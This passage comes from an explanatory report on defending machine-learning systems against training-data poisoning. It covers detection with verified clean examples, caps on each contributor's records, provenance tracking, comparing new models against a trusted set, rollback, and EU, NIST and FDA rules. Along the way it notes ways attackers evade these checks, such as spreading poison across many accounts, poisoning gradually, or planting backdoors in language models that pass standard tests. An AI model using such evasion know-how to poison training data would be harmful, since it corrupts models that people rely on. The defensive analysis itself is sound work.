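The clean examples had to cover all the classes. When the researchers picked them at random, SAGE needed about five poisoned examples instead of two to find most of the poison, and it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before.

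Finding even two poisoned images may take a lot of work. If 1% of images are poisoned, an inspector who picked images at random would have to look at about 200 to find two. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this type. An inspector who missed that many would need to look at about 1,400. The search may be easier in a real incident, for example if one account sent all the poisoned images.

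Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images, and not against attackers who try to evade it, for instance by making the poisoned images less like one another. They also did not test what happens if a poisoned image is mistakenly included among the verified clean examples. In earlier work, one defence that relied on 100 supposedly clean images did worse than picking images at random when a single one of them was poisoned.

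### Controls around retraining

An operator can also limit what enters the training data and check each new model before release. One of the simplest measures is to cap the number of records accepted from each contributor. In the monthly example, where an attacker supplies 50 of 1,000 records, all at (1, 0), a model updated on one month's data has a slope of −0.27. If the 50 records come from one account and the operator accepts at most five per account, the slope is 0.26. The attacker then needs ten accounts to do the original damage, so the cap's effectiveness depends on the checks on new accounts. Caps are also less useful when ordinary contributions are large. In the warfarin data, the average contributor supplied almost 2% of the records, so a cap that let most contributors submit all their records would not have stopped a 2% attack.

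A cap on the number of records leaves an attacker free to choose the most harmful ones. In federated-learning simulations, Shejwalkar and colleagues successfully tested a cap on each device's influence, which limits the effect of especially harmful records as well as large numbers of them.

Records of who supplied each training point, and when, let an operator remove everything from a suspect source and refit the model. They can also make a test like RONI more sensitive. In the worked example, removing one of the two poisoned points raises the slope from 0 to 0.16, while removing both raises it to 0.40. If the records show that one contributor sent both, the operator can test them together and see the whole effect. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea for regularly retrained systems and reported better detection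 than existing methods. Testing by source works less well if the attacker spreads the points over many accounts.

Origin also includes whether a file is still the one that the dataset's makers collected, which Carlini and colleagues' fingerprint checks can establish.

Before releasing a retrained model, an operator can compare it with the old one on a trusted set. The set needn't be large if the damage is widespread. Suppose that poisoning raises a dosing model's average error from 8.5 to 11 mg a week, as in the 2% warfarin experiment, and that the change in error varies between patients with a standard deviation of 8 mg. With 100 trusted patients, the average change would be about three times its standard error, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

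The comparison is much weaker against backdoors and other integrity attacks, which is why the poisoned language models passed standard tests. Gradual attacks can also go undetected if the operator compares each model only with the one before. A rule that accepts any rise in error below 2% would allow a rise of 1% a month, which compounds to almost 13% in a year. Also comparing each new model with a fixed older version would reveal the accumulated change. The trusted set needs regular additions from a verified source, or drift will make it unrepresentative.

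Rollback means returning to an earlier model when a new one is faulty. Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm rule for anomaly detectors is a version of rollback, and their simulations supported the limit it places on the attacker. For other models, restoring the old parameters is not enough under cumulative retraining, because the poisoned records remain in the stored data and will damage the next model too unless the operator finds and removes them. The operator therefore needs to keep earlier versions of both the data and the model.

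No study described here tested these controls together on a deployed system that retrains on outside data. Bursztein, drawing on his work at Google, recommended several of them, including limits on each user's contribution and a fixed test set that every new classifier must pass. He did not publish measurements of how well they work.

### Legal and official requirements

The European Union's AI Act makes protection against poisoning a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. Developers of systems that go on learning after release must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article doesn't prescribe a method or set a maximum error. These duties do not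 apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance. Its suggested mitigations include cleaning the training data, trimmed losses like TRIM's and votes among several models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with retraining more directly. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the planned changes, their risks, and how it will make and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without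 a new application for each one.
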